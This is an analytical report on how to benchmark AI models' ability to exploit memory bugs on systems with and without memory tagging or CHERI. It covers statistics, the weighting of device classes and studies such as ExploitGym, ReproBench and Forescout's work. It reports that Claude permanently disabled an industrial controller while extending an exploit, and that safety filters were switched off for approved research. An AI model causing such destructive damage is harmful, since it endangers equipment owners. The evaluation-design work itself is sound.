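Attackers can crash their own practice machines as often as they like, but crashing the victim's machine may expose them. Current tests mostly don't distinguish between these crashes. Lee and Brumley let a model submit any number of attempts and keep every grade it earns. Their three-layout rule would almost always reject an exploit that guesses a tag, but a test that accepted one success from unlimited tries would count the same exploit as fully reliable.

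A better method is to let the model practise freely, then run its finished exploit on, say, 20 freshly started machines without letting the model change it. The share of runs that succeed gives *p*, the chance that one attempt works. Suppose that *d* is the chance that somebody notices a crash and stops the attack. An attacker who keeps trying either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back at the start. The overall chance of success, *P*, is therefore

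P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

The table applies this to an exploit that depends on guessing one of 16 tags and to one that works 19 times in 20.

| Chance that somebody notices a crash | Exploit that guesses a tag | Exploit that works 19 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 12% | 97% |
| 100% | 6% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the target restarts with new random tags and that every failure causes a crash. A test without a penalty for retries would rate the two exploits almost equally, although the tag-guessing one is nearly useless against a careful victim. Because *d* depends on the victim, testers should publish *p* and let readers apply their own estimate of *d*.

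Irregular plans a related measure based on challenges in which the model must reach its goal without triggering chosen logs, alerts or rate limits. That would also cover quiet failures, such as a rejected login, which the formula doesn't count.

### Where to get the bugs

Few public exploits exist for machines with tagging or CHERI, so a model is unlikely to have memorised one that solves the task. For the same reason, testers often won't know whether a given bug can be exploited on these machines. *ExploitGym* has the same problem on ordinary machines, because it lacks a known exploit for many of its tasks and some may be impossible.

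Testers can plant bugs themselves, choosing the type and putting the same mistake in every build. No model can have read about a planted bug beforehand. But testers might plant bugs they already know how to exploit, and the results would then depend on the testers' imagination as much as on real software. A planted bug may also stand out from the code around it.

Recently patched bugs are more realistic, provided they became public after the model's training data ended. AI tools are adding to the supply of these bugs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Helps Crack Apple M5 Security Within A Week* (2026) reports that, according to Mozilla, Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But each published explanation of how to exploit a patched bug makes it a worse test, so testers would have to keep replacing old bugs.

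Calif had already exploited the two macOS bugs in its challenge on an M5 Mac, so it knew the challenge could be solved. Blazakis and colleagues say that going from discovery to a polished exploit took about five days. This helps show how hard the task is, but it doesn't measure human skill alone because the team had help from Mythos Preview. At five days per bug, a similar team would need 200 working days to set an expert baseline for 40 bugs. Testers would probably have to limit the baseline to a random subset of about ten bugs, which would take 50 days.

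The meaning of the score depends on how testers choose the bugs. A random sample of recent memory bugs would measure how often an attacker with a typical bug succeeds under tagging. A set limited to bugs that experts have already exploited under tagging would measure how well the model can bypass it. Testers need both sets and should keep the two scores separate.

### What can 40 bugs show?

Suppose a model exploits none of 40 bugs on a tagged machine. If its true success rate were *r*, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − r)⁴⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at one-sided 95% confidence:

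1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7% of bugs. At that rate, an attacker with several dozen bugs could expect a few to work. The model would have to fail on 149 bugs to rule out a rate above 2%, and on 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

Repeated runs on the same bugs give a better estimate of how well a model does on those bugs, but not of how well it would do on others. Jang and colleagues make this point about their own results, which include 990 outcomes from only 45 tasks.

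Now suppose a newer model takes the same 40 bugs and succeeds on some of them. If the two models were equally good, each bug that only one of them exploited would be equally likely to favour either. The chance that five such bugs would all favour the newer model is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

Four successes would give a p-value of 0.06, so a tester using the usual 5% threshold would need five to call the change statistically significant. A model with a true success rate of 10% would get at least five only 37% of the time. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the true rate would have to be about 16%.

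With separate sets of bugs for each model, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would take about 134 bugs per model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.08² ≈ 134

Forty bugs are enough for other questions. If a model exploited 24 of them without protection and three with tagging, that would be enough to show that tagging had helped. Forty are also enough to measure improvement on a step where models already succeed fairly often, since detecting a rise from 20% to 50% takes about 36 bugs per model by the same formula.

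Testers have good reason to start some tests partway through an exploit. Jang and colleagues found that giving agents an input that triggers the bug raised the best agent's score from 14 to 23 of 25 Linux tasks and from one to eight of 20 Windows tasks. On a tagged machine, testers could supply the trigger and grade whether the agent gets past the tag check. For PAC, which acts later, they could supply the ability to read and write memory and grade only whether the agent bypasses PAC. The scores would then measure how well agents get past the protection, but not how likely they are to complete a whole attack.

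Time limits can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When *ExploitGym* extended its limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept finding exploits. If a defence only makes an exploit take longer, a test with a short limit would count the attempt as a failure.

### What evaluators had built by late 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an AI exploit benchmark that pairs builds with and without memory tagging or CHERI, though a laboratory could have a private one. Calif's challenge used a fully protected target, but it covered only two bugs and had no matching run with the defence off.

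Irregular's phones come closest to a standing test on protected devices. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) dates the first version of the design to June 2026, after six months of work. Models start from a fixed position, such as an ordinary app or an incoming text message, and must reach a goal such as reading the owner's contacts. The phones keep their usual protections. Irregular plants no bugs on them and gives no hints, and a hidden value confirms success. Irregular also records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name, and a model working through the browser that mentions this name has probably got past the browser's limits.

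These tests show whether a model can attack a real phone, but they can't isolate the effect of memory tagging. Nobody knows in advance which bug the model will use, so testers can't prepare a second build without the defence. Irregular describes the protections in general terms, and whether a phone's software uses tagging depends on the phone's model and settings. A test on a Pixel 8 running Google's default software, for instance, would involve very little memory tagging.

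Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved 19 of 197 *FrontierCyber* challenges at least once. If the challenges were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share solved would be about 6% to 15%. This suggests that success rates on real systems can be so low that small tests might miss them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that a newer OpenAI model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, and turned a memory-corruption bug in a popular open-source database into code execution. Testers may therefore already be able to use a model's own discoveries as fresh bugs for paired builds, though these findings can't show how the model would do against tagging or CHERI.

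Irregular warns that a June run of one model and a September run of another aren't comparable, because bugs become public and targets get easier. The same applies to paired tests, so testers should run every model on every build within the same short period and record the exact software versions.

### Would such tests be too dangerous or too expensive?

If a benchmark teaches models to bypass tagging, the harm could outweigh the value of the measurement. Lee and Brumley point out that developers increasingly use benchmarks as a source of rewards in training, and that their grader suits this because it gives the same result every time. A public grader for each step of a tagging bypass would let any developer train a model on that skill.

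Testers can limit this by keeping the newest targets and graders private and publishing only the design and the scores. Unfiltered access to some models is already restricted in a similar way. *ExploitGym* used programmes that switch off safety filters for approved security research. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 didn't reach its first tool call in 88% of cases. Outsiders can't check results from private tasks, so testers could release older tasks once vendors have fixed the bugs and most devices have the update.

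Grading partial steps also reduces the danger, because a test can stop at a harmless marker and never produce a complete exploit. Some steps are still dangerous on their own, though. A method for learning memory tags without causing a crash would work with many different bugs, so it could be more useful to an attacker than one finished exploit, and testers should guard that step most closely.

Tests on current devices also carry the risk that a successful model will reveal a flaw affecting millions of people. Irregular reports such flaws to the vendors and withholds the technical details. Testers can mostly avoid this risk by using planted bugs or old software versions.

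The cost is considerable but not prohibitive for a large AI developer. At the $204 per run that Mythos Preview averaged on *ExploitBench*, three runs on each of 40 bugs in four builds would cost

40 × 4 × 3 × $204 ≈ $98,000

The same design with 134 bugs would cost about $328,000. Runs on protected builds could cost more or less, since a model might work longer on a harder target or stop early. Hardware, engineers and expert baselines would add to the total.

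Sharing the facilities would spread the fixed costs. A university or government institute could maintain the phones, servers and Morello boards, keep the targets private, and test models from several developers in the same week on identical machines. The results would also be easier to compare than if each developer built its own targets. Developers would have to trust the operator with versions of their models that don't refuse the work.

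## How much should unprotected older systems count?

Testers who can run the same bugs on protected and unprotected machines still have to decide how much each should count towards an overall result. That depends partly on which devices and software people use. Most lack memory tagging and CHERI, and owners replace them slowly. But people may still be using an AI model tested today when the devices and software in use have changed, and some of the most valuable targets already have tagging.

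### How slowly do people replace unprotected systems?

The iPhone 17 was the first phone with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 17 Model Popularity*, quotes figures from the developer of Widgetsmith, an app for customising the iPhone's home screen. After a year on sale, the iPhone 17 models accounted for about 20% of the app's use. MacRumors' *One in Four Smartphones Are Now iPhones* (2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher Counterpoint that iPhones make up roughly a quarter of the smartphones in use. If Widgetsmith's users are typical, the share of the world's smartphones with MIE is about

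0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

or one in 20. The app's users may buy new phones more or less often than other iPhone owners, so this is a rough figure.

iPhone 17 models make up a much larger share of sales than of phones in use. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Apple, iPhone 17 serisiyle yeni bir rekora imza attı* that they accounted for 82% of US iPhone sales in the first quarter of 2026. Charlton (2026) reports in *iPhone 17 Remains World's Best Selling Smartphone* that the standard model alone took 6% of smartphone sales worldwide in the second quarter. Slow replacement explains most of the gap between sales and use. MacRumors reports a replacement cycle of nearly four years, so owners replace roughly a quarter of their phones each year, and 82% of a quarter is about 20%. This is close to Widgetsmith's figure partly by luck, since one number is American and another is global.

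Suppose that owners go on replacing a quarter of the older iPhones each year and that every new one has tagging. The share without it would fall from 80% in autumn 2026 to

0.8 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.34

in autumn 2029, four years after MIE launched. The real decline will probably be slower, because many replaced phones go to second owners.

A more basic problem with Android phones is that many no longer get security fixes. Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026) reports that 43.6% of active Android devices ran Android 13 or older in October 2026, while Android 17, released in June, had reached 1%. Google stopped issuing security patches for Android 13 in early March, according to heise online's *Android 13*. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) counts more than three billion active Android devices, which would put about 1.3 billion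 on unsupported versions. This is consistent with Google's warning in February that over a billion Android phones were at risk, reported in Jungco's *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (2026). Attackers don't need to find new bugs in these phones, because the fixes Google publishes for newer versions reveal flaws that will stay unpatched on the old ones.

Android version numbers show which phones get patches, but not which ones use memory tagging (MTE). A phone can run Android 17 on a chip without MTE, or have a chip that supports MTE but with the feature turned off.

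No one appears to publish a count of servers that enforce memory tags, but the share must be small, since x86 processors can't yet enforce them and Arm cloud customers would have to opt in. Servers also spend weeks exposed to flaws that already have a fix. The median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by the security company Eclypsium. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches, up from about 20% a year earlier.

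Industrial equipment probably changes most slowly. If a hypothetical factory replaced 5% of its controllers each year, 81% of today's controllers would still be running after four years, compared with 32% of phones at the rate above. Age is also a problem in cheaper devices. Researchers tried dozens of known attacks on 3,569 software versions from 566 router and camera models, and found that a large portion of the vulnerable devices were no longer supported, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

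Some devices no longer have a vendor to fix their flaws. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a study in which the security company Forescout used AI to search embedded software, the code built into equipment such as routers and controllers. One target was a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had closed. The search found seven flaws specific to that device, including administrator credentials that nobody could change.

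Attackers go after old industrial equipment. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a recent campaign against US water utilities, energy companies and factories targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and machinery. This is good evidence that such equipment is at risk, but weaker evidence that exploit tests should weight it heavily. As Forescout points out, attackers can often control an exposed controller through the same protocols its engineers use, without exploiting a software flaw.

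### Why the newest targets may matter more

One argument for giving tagged systems more weight is that the people and institutions most worth attacking update first. This is convincing for ministers, executives and others whom spyware customers pay to watch, since they can easily afford a new phone every year. Large software companies also have a head start on patching. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early access to Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. If these organisations fix most of their easy bugs, their attackers will depend more on getting past the defences.

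The argument is weaker for hospitals and water utilities, because they are valuable targets and some of their equipment is old and hard to patch or take offline.

Another argument is that a test should give a warning before attackers have the skill it measures. Developers can restrict a model or strengthen its safeguards within weeks, but a phone maker can't add new circuits to phones it has already sold. If testers weight tagged phones by their present share of about 5%, a model could learn to defeat tagging and barely raise its total score.

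The date that the scoring weights reflect also matters, because models stay in use after testing. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Someone who downloaded it in 2026 could still use it in 2029, when perhaps two thirds of iPhones will have tagging. Testers should therefore weight an open-weight model's results by the systems it is likely to be used against over several years, not only those in use on the day of the test.

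### A weighted score and what it hides

A tester could combine the results in one score. Let *s*ₖ be the model's success rate on platform class *k*, and let *w*ₖ(t) be the weight of that class at time *t*, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is

S(t) = Σ wₖ(t) × sₖ

In the invented example below, legacy systems have few of the older mitigations, hardened systems have defences such as randomised addresses and sandboxes, and tagged systems add memory tagging. The example uses the same model at both dates and changes only the weight given to each type of system.

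| Class | Success rate | Weight today | Adds to score | Weight in a few years | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 0.50 | 70% | 0.350 | 40% | 0.200 |
| Hardened | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 | 30% | 0.060 |
| Tagged | 0.02 | 10% | 0.002 | 30% | 0.006 |
| Total | | 100% | **0.392** | 100% | **0.266** |

The score falls by about a third because people have bought new hardware. The model's ability has not changed, but a reader who saw only the two totals would probably think it had become weaker.

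Now suppose that a newer model succeeds on 15% of tagged systems and does no better on the other two. Its score with the later weights is

0.200 + 0.060 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.305

which is still well below 0.392, although the newer model is seven and a half times as successful against tagging. New hardware took 0.126 off the score, and the improvement in skill added back only 0.039.

Keeping the weights fixed, as statisticians do when they price the same basket of goods each year, would at least make the score move in the right direction. With today's weights, the newer model would score 0.405 and the older one 0.392, but a test with a few dozen bugs would be too noisy to detect that rise of about 3%.

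The average also treats all successes as equally harmful. With the later weights and the older model, legacy systems contribute 0.200 to the average and tagged systems 0.006, so a successful attack on a tagged system would have to do 33 times as much harm as one on a legacy system for the two classes to account for equal harm. With the newer model, it would have to do only about 4.4 times as much. If tagged systems include the phones of people whom governments want to spy on, the class with the lowest success rate in the table could easily account for the most harm.

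Aiming for a precise total can even leave too few tests on the tagged systems. To estimate the total as precisely as possible with a fixed number of bugs, a tester should divide them in proportion to

wₖ × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ))

if every bug costs the same to test. With 120 bugs, the later weights and the older model's success rates, this gives about 66 bugs to legacy systems, 40 to hardened ones and 14 to tagged ones. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail on all 14 tagged bugs 75% of the time. Even at 15% it would fail on all of them about one time in ten, and the tester would miss the change that mattered most. Testers should therefore decide how many bugs each class needs separately from how much the class counts in the total.

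### What should the weights measure?

The example doesn't say where its weights come from. Testers could base them on at least four things, which favour different systems.

| Weight by | Systems it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Older phones and other consumer devices | A spare tablet counts as much as a hospital server. |
| Exposure to attack | Routers, firewalls and controllers that strangers can reach over the internet | Owners can change it in a day by disconnecting a device or opening a service. |
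| Harm from a successful attack | Industrial equipment, and the phones of people whom spies target | It rests on judgements about rare events. |
| Attacker demand | Whatever attackers have used recently | AI may make other attacks cheap enough to become popular. |

The number of devices is the easiest to measure, at least for phones, but probably the least useful by itself. Exposure can change the ranking completely. Firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network are a small part of the installed base, but they are constantly exposed to the internet. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 Verizon finding that attacks on vulnerabilities in such equipment had increased eightfold in a year.

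Records of attacks are the best evidence of what attackers want, and they mostly point to older targets. The same article says that more than 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 were in end-of-life products. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* notes that most attacks don't use previously unknown flaws. This supports testing how well models turn published fixes into working exploits, as *ExploitBench* does.

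Attack records show what attackers chose in the past, which partly depended on what was easy. Forescout expects attackers' preference for using engineering protocols rather than exploits against industrial controllers to weaken as AI makes the exploits easier to develop. The weights may therefore depend on the success rates, although the formula treats the two as separate.

An average also describes few real attackers. A criminal who will take any victim can concentrate on the easiest class, so the relevant figure in the example is 0.5. A spy who wants one person's phone can't choose the target's hardware, and if that phone has tagging, the figure is 0.02. The average of 0.266 describes an attacker who picks targets at random in proportion to the weights.

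Testers should therefore report the success rate for each class beside any total, along with the number of bugs behind each rate, the weights and the date the weights apply to. A hospital or a phone maker could then apply its own weights. For tagged systems, testers should give the upper confidence limit as well as the observed rate. A developer that needs a single trigger for extra safeguards could set a separate threshold for each class, so that a fall in the success rate on legacy systems couldn't cancel out a rise on tagged ones.

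### Are models weaker on old embedded systems?

Old systems may not be the easiest to attack, although the example has so far assumed that they are. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that language models do best on material resembling their training data, such as the Linux kernel and the major browsers. They therefore expected Mythos Preview, used out of the box, to be least able to find or exploit bugs in industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. They cited no test of this, and they warned that an attacker with expertise in one of these fields could still use the model to great effect.

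The best test of models working alone partly supports them. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only the CVE numbers of 30 known flaws in the software of internet-connected devices. For each flaw, the model had to find and download the right software, unpack it, identify the faulty program, run it without the device and trigger the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Only eight of the 150 pairings of model and flaw (5.3%) succeeded on the real software. In 45.3% of the runs, the model built a simulation of the flaw, which earned no credit for running the program or triggering the flaw.

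Unfamiliar code doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, though. He and colleagues trace many of the failures to missing device software, or to programs that expected hardware the test machine didn't have. Two flaws accounted for 12 of the 16 successful runs. One was in a device with the same processor architecture as the test machine, and for the other the model could start the device's whole operating system in an emulator. The most successful model, GLM-5.2, reproduced five of the 30 flaws, which He and colleagues attribute to persistence in obtaining the software and better planning for failure. An attacker could avoid much of this work by buying the device. The study didn't include Mythos Preview or a matching set of flaws in ordinary software, so it can't show that old devices are harder for models than a browser.

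*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes similar trouble with small but real embedded software. The agents couldn't locate flaws correctly unless their human operators insisted on validation, and the analysis sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model can handle at once. One agent asked its operators to buy devices for testing. Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *VEXAIoT* about agents that attack connected devices, but they tested theirs in ten scenarios on practice systems that are vulnerable by design.

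In a harder test on real industrial equipment, Forescout asked Claude to adapt a known exploit from one WAGO controller to a similar model. The researchers had no source code and couldn't watch the controller's memory as it ran. They got the exploit working after steering Claude away from several dead ends. The final stage cost $535.74 in model use and took 8 hours and 32 minutes. When they asked Claude to extend the exploit, it permanently disabled the controller. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI.

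The strongest evidence for Schneier and Lie's warning about experts is the larger Forescout study that examined the access point. Its main targets were ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network, including stacks in industrial and medical equipment. The researchers used their earlier investigations to write 32 rules for spotting suspicious code. Claude models then checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit the code the rules flagged. The team confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown, for about $1,200 to $2,300 in model costs.

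Help Net Security compares the study's 90 hours, about 80 of them spent on validation, with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in a Forescout project from 2020 and 2021. The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the 90 hours leave out the time spent building the system, the earlier project covered 14 stacks rather than ten, and it had already included seven of those ten. The system also found only 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities, and about two thirds of its 312 candidates were not confirmed. Even so, 66 new flaws in embedded software would be hard to explain if the models were nearly useless there.

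In the study, inspecting programs without their source code cost about six times as much, and the system was better at finding memory errors than mistakes in logic or design. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* that AI had "dramatically compressed the work" without removing the need for experts.

Schneier and Lie were probably right about models used without help, although the difficulty of getting old software to run seems to matter at least as much as the unfamiliarity of its code. With tools built by specialists, the same kind of model can find many flaws in old embedded software. A test should therefore treat embedded equipment as a separate category and report two success rates for it, one for the model alone and one for the model with specialist tools.

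Specialist tools could change the total a great deal. If half of the legacy weight in the earlier example belongs to embedded equipment, and the model succeeds there 5% of the time alone and 40% of the time with specialist tools, then with today's weights it would score 0.23 alone and 0.36 with the tools. Those two success rates are invented, and no published test has measured both on the same set of old devices.
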